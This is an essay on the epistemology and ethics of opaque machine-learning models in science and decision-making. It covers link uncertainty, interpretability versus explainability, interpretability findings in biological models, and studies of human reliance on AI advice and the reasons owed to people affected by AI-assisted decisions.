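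Dilution also helps least with rare events, which are a major reason to want bigger ensembles. If 5 of the 512 forecasts show a cyclone, the estimated chance is about 1%. If 3 of those 5 are impossible, the estimate should be about 0.4%. Those three faults would more than double the estimated risk of a cyclone, though the same number would hardly affect a rain forecast.

If 30% of the forecasts showed rain, that would not establish a 30% chance of rain, even if all the forecasts were physically possible, because they come from a model and are not a random sample of future weather. SEEDS's developers therefore corrected the ensemble for known biases and compared its probabilities with past weather withheld from training. That comparison supports future forecasts only if the conditions that affect the model's accuracy stay similar, and judging whether they will requires knowledge of the weather.

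Rathkopf uses these cases to answer Alvarado, who argues that people can't rely on an opaque system for rigorous work without knowing how and why it fails. Rathkopf replies that people don't need to trace each error to its source in the network if they know when errors tend to occur and how to recognise or limit them. This seems right for AlphaFold's disordered regions, which biologists had studied independently. But the argument covers only the errors people have thought to look for. A new kind of mistake that violated no known rule and received a high confidence score would pass through the workflow undetected.

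### When nobody can check

Rathkopf accepts that workflows like these require mature knowledge of the subject, and that building a reliable workflow without that knowledge may be impossible. The difficulty is greatest where AI might be most useful, because an output unlike anything in the training data could be either a hallucination or a discovery. Rathkopf describes a method that removed 95% of a model's hallucinations by discarding outputs when the model's predictions fluctuated unusually during generation. The researchers tested it on artificial data, where they knew what a correct output looked like. In a new area of science, the same filter might discard discoveries along with hallucinations.

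Sometimes nobody can check a particular output, but people can check others like it. If a model predicts what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, a doctor can't check that prediction, but a trial can show how often such predictions come true for untreated patients. That record supports the prediction to the extent that the patient resembles the people in the trial. Nobody can check the classifier of "criminal" faces even in this way, because there is no independent measurement of criminality to compare its outputs with.

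In other cases a check is possible, but most people can't do it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI, the committee and the record of the company's earlier proofs until they could see this one.

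If nobody can check an output or others like it, the only evidence left is about the model, so how it works matters again. A mechanistic account helps most if it breaks the output into claims that people can check separately, as BenevolentAI's graph did for baricitinib. Without such claims, the output, like the knot network's prediction before the proof, may be a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish the result.

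## How does transparency for performance differ from transparency for scientific understanding?

The mathematicians who studied knots measured what influenced their network's predictions because they wanted to learn about knots, while the pneumonia researchers examined their models to find out whether hospitals could use them safely. An inspection can succeed for one of these purposes and fail for the other.

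People inspect a model to answer at least three questions: will it keep working, why does it behave as it does, and what can they learn from it about the world? A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which networks trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately. When researchers probed the networks' internal activity for signs of Newtonian mechanics, they consistently found that the networks had not learned it.

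The accurate predictions are a reason to expect the networks to do well on similar orbits. The probes help explain the networks' behaviour by ruling out one account of how they compute a path. Neither result reveals anything new about gravity. Nobody would conclude from the probes that planets don't obey Newton's laws, but only because physicists already know those laws. In a field where the laws are unknown, a researcher could easily mistake a description of the network for a description of what the network models.

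### Working well without the right physics

Testing a model under new conditions gives the most direct evidence that it will keep working. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses a network that replaces a slow part of a climate model. The network was highly accurate on its test cases but could not handle sea-surface temperature increases of more than 4°C, which went beyond anything in its training data. The philosopher Kawamleh, whom the paper cites, attributes this to the network's failure to represent physical processes such as convection, the rising of warm air. Researchers could find the limit without looking inside the network, but knowing that it didn't represent convection would have given them a reason to test warmer oceans first.

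AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of DeepMind's protein model, shows that a system can work very well without the right physics. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who attribute its success to a nearly complete library of known structures for single protein domains, which means that few proteins differ much from its training examples. It can accurately predict the fold of a haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain would never take that shape without haem, the iron-containing group it carries. Biologists who need the shape can rely on the prediction, but they learn little from it about how the protein folds.

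In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) separate a model's structure from its scientific content. They call a model interpretable if people can follow or approximate how it works, and explainable if they can also relate its parts to knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1 in SI units, though only the first value matches observations. In their view, a scientific discovery needs both properties, but a network that only speeds up an existing simulation can remain largely a black box, as long as it reproduces the simulation's results and physicists know where it stops being valid.

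Explaining why networks behave as they do is a scientific project in its own right. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and activation during training, so the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. They expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, based partly on regularities that appear across many systems and tasks. Such a theory might describe how a network's accuracy improves with more data. But a law that applied equally to networks trained on data about moles and data about weather could not show what makes a mole malignant.

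### What a network's functions show

Durán holds that the functions that computed a network's output show only how robust the algorithm is, and only in a very limited way. A robust model keeps performing well when details change. Wu and Zhang had some evidence that their classifier of "criminal" faces was robust. They changed the network's architecture, retrained every layer and got the same accuracy, so their result did not depend on one set of weights. This was not evidence that faces reveal criminality, because a new network can pick up the same flaw in the photographs.

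Durán's distinction between procedural accuracy and output accuracy helps show how performance differs from scientific understanding. A face classifier could have both kinds of accuracy, making no computing errors and putting every photograph in the right set, yet detect only who had taken the picture.

Durán therefore separates technical performance from adequacy for science, which also depends on whether a system's concepts and assumptions fit what researchers know about the subject. Durán adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and hyperparameters, settings such as the number of layers. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a network on 100 cases each, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will probably score at least 89% by luck. On new cases, it would usually score about 80%. But even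 a version that scored 89% on the new cases might be detecting the wrong thing.

Durán is right that functions alone can't settle a scientific question. They can still suggest what to investigate, as the knot network did.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a network is "link uncertainty", not the network's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

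Sullivan starts with a model that anyone can follow, Thomas Schelling's 1971 simulation of a neighbourhood. Two types of coins on a checkerboard represent people of different races. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. The board eventually becomes segregated, even though no coin needs a majority of its neighbours to be of its own type.

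Schelling's model of segregation is completely transparent. It shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It did not explain why any real city was segregated, because nobody had evidence that such preferences governed where people moved. Researchers found limited evidence that they did about twenty years later. If institutional racism had caused all real segregation, the model would explain none of it, and studying the model more closely would not have changed that.

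Not knowing a model's details can also be harmless. If a climate model calculates factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, a scientist using it doesn't have to know which method the program uses.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. Deep Patient learned from the medical records of more than 700,000 people. Its developers tested its predictions for 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, on 76,214 patients and found a 15% improvement in accuracy. But it had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The developers suspected it struggled because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests didn't distinguish the people who would develop it. This suggests the model relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which can predict a disease without helping to cause it. Sullivan concludes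 that Deep Patient offers hypotheses about disease but can't yet explain why people fall ill.

The second network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Its link to the phenomenon is much stronger because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so a doctor can use the model to help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. The link holds only for some patients because most of the training photographs showed white skin.

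The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each of two people, it correctly picked the one who identified as gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both facial features and sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that many of the features it tracked, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, were cultural and had nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The network's accuracy is therefore very little evidence for the theory.

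### How much of the network does a scientist need to understand?

Sullivan's comparison shows that the link matters, but because all three networks are opaque, it can't show that opacity is irrelevant. In a similar reply, the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that understanding a phenomenon through a network requires more insight into the network than Sullivan allows.

A scientist can ignore how a program calculates a factorial because she knows exactly what the answer should be for any number, but nobody has such a rule for recognising handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard collection of labelled digits contains 70,000. A user knows how well a neural network did on some of those 70,000 images, but not what function it computes.

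Sullivan thinks heatmaps can give enough of a general idea of how a network works. Räz and Beisbart reply that each map covers only one input. Some popular methods of producing the maps also fail a basic test of whether the map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights or training data.

Räz and Beisbart mainly argue that a network can predict well for the wrong reasons, as the mole classifier did when it relied on rulers. If the classifier flagged a mole because of a ruler, medical evidence about how moles look doesn't support that flag, however strong the evidence is. Researchers have to know roughly what a network responds to before they can tell which link needs evidence. Räz and Beisbart conclude that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are not independent problems.

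Sullivan can accept much of this. The original paper would already rule out a wolf classifier that relied on snow, and in later work Sullivan says that the high-level features a model uses matter, not its inner details. The remaining disagreements are over whether current tools reveal those features well enough and what counts as understanding. Räz and Beisbart agree that networks can reveal correlations and suggest hypotheses, but deny that this explains why something happens.

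Räz and Beisbart also hope that a general theory of why networks succeed on new data will help. When researchers randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training images, networks could still memorise them. With the correct labels, similar networks learn patterns that work on new images, and nobody can fully explain the difference. Räz and Beisbart argue that proving a network would do well even in the worst case would make it less likely that the network relies on a misleading clue.

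Such a proof would help less than they suggest, because it would depend on assumptions about the data. If a hospital put rulers beside suspicious moles when photographing them, a network that relied on the rulers could meet the guarantee for those photographs, but nobody would learn anything about moles from the guarantee.

The two sides have since moved closer on cases where mistakes are harmful. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that models need stronger external validation and more internal transparency when errors carry a greater risk of harm.

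Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Schelling's model proposed a mechanism without evidence that it operated in real cities, whereas a machine learning model learns from real data but doesn't reveal the mechanism behind the patterns it finds, a problem Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". This description fits Deep Patient well, since the records do predict later illness but nobody can tell from the model which entries reflect causes. It fits the orientation network less well, because it is also unclear whether the pattern that network found concerns faces or photographs.

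### Explaining the model or the phenomenon

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, gives names to two aims that this debate often mixes. Mechanistic interpretability concerns how a network turns inputs into outputs, which is typically what computer scientists want to know. Phenomenological interpretability concerns how the outputs inform people about the real world or agree with it, which matters more to biologists or doctors. ("Phenomenological" refers here to the phenomena that scientists study, not to conscious experience.)

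Critics of post-hoc explanations usually ask how closely an explanation matches the model. Oh argues that scientists should also compare both the explanation and the model with the phenomenon. This can change which explanation is better. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10 of 100 moles, and a simple rule meant to explain it agrees with it on 90. If the 10 moles they disagree on are the ones the classifier got wrong, the rule is right about all 100, because a mole is either malignant or harmless. If they disagree on 10 other moles, the rule is right about only 80.

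A dermatologist who wants to learn about moles should prefer the rule that is always right, but an engineer checking the classifier shouldn't rely on that rule, because it doesn't show any of the classifier's mistakes. Neither could tell from the classifier alone which rule is always right, since that takes biopsies.

### Hypotheses from inside a model

In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reported a medical hypothesis drawn from a model called Pleiades. The neuroscience company Prima Mente had built Pleiades to work with DNA and the chemical marks on it, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. According to the biotechnology news site GEN, the model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens. It detected the disease well, but it might have been using any of a huge number of signals. Goodfire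 explains that Prima Mente needed to narrow them down before testing specific ones in experiments.

Goodfire's analysis of the internals suggested that the model relied on the lengths of the DNA fragments. To test this, the company trained a much simpler model on fragment length alone. This simpler model had an AUC of 0.78, well above the 0.5 expected if fragment length carried no information about the disease.

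This result is more direct evidence about patients than about Pleiades. Even if Goodfire had misread the model's internals and Pleiades mostly used something else, fragment length would still predict the disease in these data. To show that Pleiades relies on length, researchers would have to change the lengths in its input and see whether its outputs changed.

Goodfire called this a pilot study. Its *Life Sciences* page reports that a readable classifier based on the finding also worked on an independent group of patients. That is a stronger test, because patients and healthy volunteers in a single study can differ for irrelevant reasons, such as how a clinic stored their blood. It still doesn't explain why the lengths differ, so Jensen's mechanism uncertainty remains.

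Oh's main example is a 2024 study in which researchers trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained sections of the pancreas. Accounts of the disease have concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best model focused on two other cell types and on nerve structures. The explanations also suggested that islets, the clusters that contain these cells, lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and found a significant difference after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. These measurements describe the tissue regardless of what the model was using. They don't establish whether the fat cells contribute to diabetes or gather there because of it, and a new group of patients would provide a stronger test.

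A much larger search had weaker results when researchers tested it. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) examined models trained on gene activity in individual cells. It found 29,864 connections between biological processes that it classed as new because the connected groups shared fewer than three genes in reference databases. An incorrect connection could meet that condition as well as a real discovery.

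The map agreed well with known biology at the level of whole processes. For example, it placed the response to DNA damage and the cell cycle in the right order. The researchers then checked its predictions about single genes against a laboratory experiment that had used CRISPRi, a technique for turning genes down. The predictions got the direction of the effect right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so a prediction from the circuits is only weak evidence of the direction of an effect.

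*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that attention, the part of these models that relates genes to one another, captures which genes are active together but adds no distinct information about which genes control others. Two genes can be active together because a third switches both on, so turning one down may not affect the other. Posner and colleagues add that such models don't yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene.

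Researchers can sometimes get a useful tool out of these models anyway. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) extracted a compact, reusable algorithm for analysing the development of blood cells and found that it performed competitively. Its performance shows that the model contains useful information about blood cells, but not that the algorithm has revealed anything biologists didn't know.

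Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that as networks learn to generalise, they develop internal structures that compress information about the world. Protein models offer some support, since researchers have found features in them that match binding sites, the places where proteins attach to other molecules. But biologists recognised these features because they already knew about binding sites. Training also encourages a network to compress whatever predicts its data. If knowing which genes are active together is enough to predict the activity of undisturbed cells, training may never push a network to learn which genes control which.

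### Repairing a model without learning about its subject

Goodfire also uses internal evidence to improve models. *Don’t Fight Backprop*, Web Directions' summary of an interview about the company's work, describes how Goodfire reduced a language model's hallucinations. The researchers guided further training with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and kept the probe fixed during that training. If the model then stops inventing the date of a treaty, its users see fewer false dates, but historians learn nothing about the treaty.

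The classifier that sorted posts about Christianity and atheism is a similar case. Removing accidental words such as "Posting" from its training data made it more accurate on new web pages, although nobody learned, or needed to learn, anything about either subject from the change.

### Telling the two kinds of transparency apart

One practical test is to ask whether a claim would still matter if somebody deleted the network. A claim about patients or cells would matter as much as before, but a claim about the network would be of little use. Another test is to ask what observation would show that the claim is wrong.

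| Claim | What would count against it | Still useful without the network? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier relies on the word "Posting" | Its outputs stay the same when someone removes the word | No |
| The orbit network doesn't use Newton's laws | A better probe finds them, and changing what it finds changes the predicted path | No |
| Fragment length differs in Alzheimer's disease | New patients show no difference | Yes |
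| One gene switches another off | The second gene stays inactive when someone turns the first one down | Yes |

Repeating an analysis on other networks is useful for both performance and scientific understanding, but it can't replace observations of the subject being studied. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about the internals of biological models. It compared each with a null model, which shows what to expect without the proposed structure, and repeated the tests on three types of tissue, three random seeds and separate groups of genes. A pattern that passes is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It could still come from a flaw in the data, because two networks can both represent genes that are active together as genes that control each other. The circuit-tracing study found 1,142 connections shared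 by its two models, but this agreement is weaker evidence than a laboratory test would be.

Researchers who want to read causes from a model can first test their method on a system whose causes they know. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) did this with an artificial system of genes in which the researchers had specified every causal connection. They could compare the model's explanations with the mechanism that had generated the data. If a method misses the causes in a system like this, researchers have little reason to trust its account of real cells. Success is weaker evidence, since real cells may be far more complicated.

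Some findings serve both performance and scientific understanding. The asthma rule gave the pneumonia researchers a reason to distrust their networks. Combined with what they knew about hospital practice, it also suggested that intensive care was beneficial.

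## Does a decision about a person need reasons as well as accuracy?

An output can be true and well supported without making it right to act on it. That requires normative justification, which also depends on the stakes and on what the people affected are owed.

Durán and Jongsma accept this, although they think reliability is enough to justify believing an output. They say a doctor must be justified in believing an algorithm's results before acting on them, but that this belief alone doesn't justify the action. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To put safety first, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

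Doctors can disagree in this way even if they accept the same estimate of the risk. Suppose they all believe that the baby has a 20% chance of developing the infection. Giving antibiotics now is the better choice if

chance of infection × harm of treating it late > chance of no infection × harm of needless antibiotics

Suppose an algorithm estimates a 20% chance that a baby needs antibiotics. A doctor who thinks late treatment is ten times as bad as needless antibiotics will treat the baby, because the expected harm of waiting (0.2 × 10 = 2) is greater than that of treating (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). A doctor who thinks late treatment is only twice as bad will wait, because the expected harm of waiting is then 0.4. A better algorithm might change the 20% estimate, but it would not settle how bad each harm is.

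### The case for accuracy alone

In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that doctors should not put explanations ahead of accuracy where medicine doesn't yet understand the underlying causes. According to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), he reasoned that doctors are often poor at explaining their own decisions and that medicine has long used treatments without knowing why they work. Choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable also harms patients. If an opaque system misses 20 cancers a year and an explainable one misses 30, a hospital that chooses the explainable one leaves ten more people undiagnosed.

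Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that other methods can achieve most of what people want from explanations. According to Buijsman, Krishnan holds that a reliable process can justify belief in an output, and that comparing outcomes across groups can expose discrimination. A bank could compare refusal rates for equally creditworthy applicants from different groups without looking inside its model. Krishnan also suggests that people can reconcile their own judgement with a system's output if they know which features the system considered.

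Buijsman reads these arguments as resting on the idea that a procedure should be judged by its results, as one might judge a criminal trial by how often it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. But Smart, James and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that when using a model requires moral justification, its reliability must be supplemented by robust human processes, which they call a moral "wrapper" around its outputs. The simplest wrapper is a person who sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Buijsman argues that this can fail even when judged by its results, because a person given accurate advice may still decide wrongly.

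### What the reliance studies found

As one example, Buijsman cites an experiment from Schemmer and Kühl's *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Buijsman reports that people were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with it, although the system was 86% accurate. The original study supports a weaker conclusion.

The experiment's 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered, saw the system's advice and could then change their answer. About half also saw explanations from LIME, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. But the researchers chose 16 reviews, eight that the system had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified. Anyone who followed all its advice would have scored 50%, so the experiment can't show that people failed to make use of an accurate system's advice.

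| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Kept a wrong answer against right advice | 70.4% | 61.1% |

The last two rows are more informative than the overall scores. Without explanations, people who disagreed with the system kept their answer about 70% of the time whether they were right or wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. People given explanations gave up more of their wrong answers than the other group did, and about as many of their right ones. Scores improved significantly more with explanations, but the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

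Buijsman's other main example is a field experiment from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could check each choice against a score. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had a system that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. Those with a system knew how accurate it was.

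Recruiters without AI made the correct choice 72.3% of the time. The 85% accurate system raised this by 2.1 percentage points and the 75% accurate one by 3.1. The claim that recruiters did worse with the better system rests on this gap, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if the two systems were equally helpful. On a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the evidence for a difference was borderline. The effect on attention was much clearer. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% accurate system spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% accurate system spent no longer.

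Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from these figures. If the company had followed the 85% accurate system's recommendations, it would have been more accurate than the recruiters who used the system by more than ten points. By this measure, the recruiters overrode good advice too often, even though they were paying less attention. Collins also suspects that the accuracy difference between the two groups wouldn't replicate, because the experimental treatment was weak and the result on the confidence score barely reached statistical significance.

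The recruiter study therefore shows that a system's accuracy can differ greatly from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Dell'Acqua didn't test explanations, so the study doesn't show that they would close the gap. Someone who thinks a decision needs only to be accurate could also cite the study as a reason to remove the recruiters instead of explaining the system to them.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

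Buijsman concedes that common explanations, such as feature-importance scores, have brought little or no improvement in most studies, but argues that people who see these explanations usually don't understand the system any better. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what real understanding would do. That may be right, but it leaves the benefit of real understanding mostly untested.

Buijsman cites studies in which explanations designed to make advice easier to check reduced overreliance, including *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). In another study Buijsman describes, people solving puzzles with a chatbot relied on it more when they saw only its answers than when they also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers kept relying on it after it became less accurate.

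Explanations can also raise people's scores without helping them spot mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that people got better at telling correct from incorrect advice. If advice is usually right, people can improve their scores just by following it more often.

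A model's accuracy record may help people more than an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed a similar experiment with hotel reviews. People who knew the model's accuracy were better than people who saw heatmaps at recognising when to prefer its judgement to their own. This may be because an accuracy figure shows how often the advice is right, and a heatmap doesn't.

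Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), think explanations may matter more to the public than to a doctor who uses an AI system. They understand trust as relying on something with little monitoring. A doctor who uses explanations to check every output is monitoring the system, so she doesn't trust it in this sense. Her checking may give patients reason to trust her and the system as a pair, but only if it catches errors.

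### Reasons for the person affected

A person may accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning. Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's application because she missed an appointment. If she knows the reason, she can reply that she was in hospital that day. She couldn't make that reply if the office told her only its error rate. Buijsman argues that such challenges also improve outcomes over time, since they expose mistakes that a check at launch would miss.

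Other philosophers whom Buijsman discusses think people are owed reasons even if giving them doesn't change outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to plan around rules and hold others accountable for mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that democratic legitimacy requires those who use AI to exercise power over people to give them explanations. Publishing a system's purpose, error rates and biases partly meets these demands. It lets people object to the system as a whole, but usually not to what it did in their own case.

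Buijsman concludes that the decision must be explainable, so an opaque model is acceptable if people can explain the decision without referring to the model. One system that meets this condition suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for patients who may have sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it by citing them.

In a breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. Suppose each catches 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, and their errors are unrelated. Together they would catch 96 of the cancers but flag almost 10% of healthy women. A woman flagged only by the system may get no reason for her recall beyond the system's track record. This seems acceptable because the recall leads to a test that a doctor can explain, and nobody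 treats her for cancer based on the flag alone.

Buijsman's third case is harder to accept. A health insurer's AI system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without AI. Every rejected claimant can therefore get reasons from a person. But suppose two people forget to attach the same receipt, and the system pays one claim while an employee rejects the other for the missing receipt. The employee can explain the rejection but not why the company treated the two people differently. If the system sends more claims from one ethnic group for review, members of that group could face more rejections even though each rejection has a sound reason. Krishnan's remedy, comparing outcomes across groups, would still be necessary.

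### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

London's point that people explain themselves poorly has some experimental support. In one study, participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving a reason also affects what people do next. When the participants chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. In a study of political opinions, people who had unknowingly justified the opposite of their original view often still held the new view a week later. Peters argues that people who state a reason tend to commit themselves to it, partly because others criticise them if they don't follow it. A recruiter who says she rejected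 someone for lack of experience will face complaints if she then hires someone equally inexperienced.

Explanations from tools such as LIME don't change how the model they describe makes later decisions. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation tool attributes its predictions to age. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. A person who gave the same false explanation might start basing her decisions on age. Peters worries that people will trust an AI explanation partly because they wrongly assume it commits the system to deciding for the reasons given.

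This argument has limits, some of which Peters acknowledges. People often don't act on their stated reasons, and Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. The commitment also doesn't help the person who received the false explanation. A judge who cites a defendant's age after being swayed by his ethnicity has still wronged him, even if she judges the next defendant by age. And people in the experiments stuck to reasons that began as mistakes, so consistency doesn't guarantee that a reason is good.

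Peters's contrast also needs adjusting for language models, whose stated reasons can influence their later answers in the same conversation. Those reasons don't affect a separate conversation about the next applicant unless someone includes them there, but the organisation that uses the model can make the commitment itself. If a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because she missed two payments, it can check that it treats other customers the same way, and she can complain if it doesn't.

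### Could a mechanistic account supply the reason?

Suppose a parole board relies on a model's risk score, and an accurate mechanistic account shows a prisoner that her score was high because of her postcode. If the postcode is wrong, she can ask the board to correct it and run the model again. The account may also defeat the board's justification if the board's rules forbid using postcodes.

The account does not show that her postcode is a fair reason to keep her in prison. Even if people from her area reoffend more often, someone still has to argue that the board may hold this against her. A trace can support a belief only when combined with a premise about the world, and supporting a decision also requires a premise about which considerations are legitimate. The board has to defend this second premise and apply it to other prisoners too.

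A mechanistic account could therefore supply part of the reason she is owed, if it identifies a consideration that she can understand and the board is willing to defend. Many accounts won't identify one. If the score came from thousands of small influences with no recognisable meaning, the board could publish them all and she would still have no argument to respond to. The board would then need its own grounds for refusing parole, as Buijsman recommends.

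Medical decisions can require less explanation. The parents of the premature baby may want to know the risk of infection, how often such estimates are right, and what each treatment involves. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors must be able to explain the treatments, not the algorithm, and this seems right where the parents share in the decision. The prisoner has no part in the board's decision. If the board tells her only that its model is right nine times in ten, she has no way to show that it is wrong in her case.
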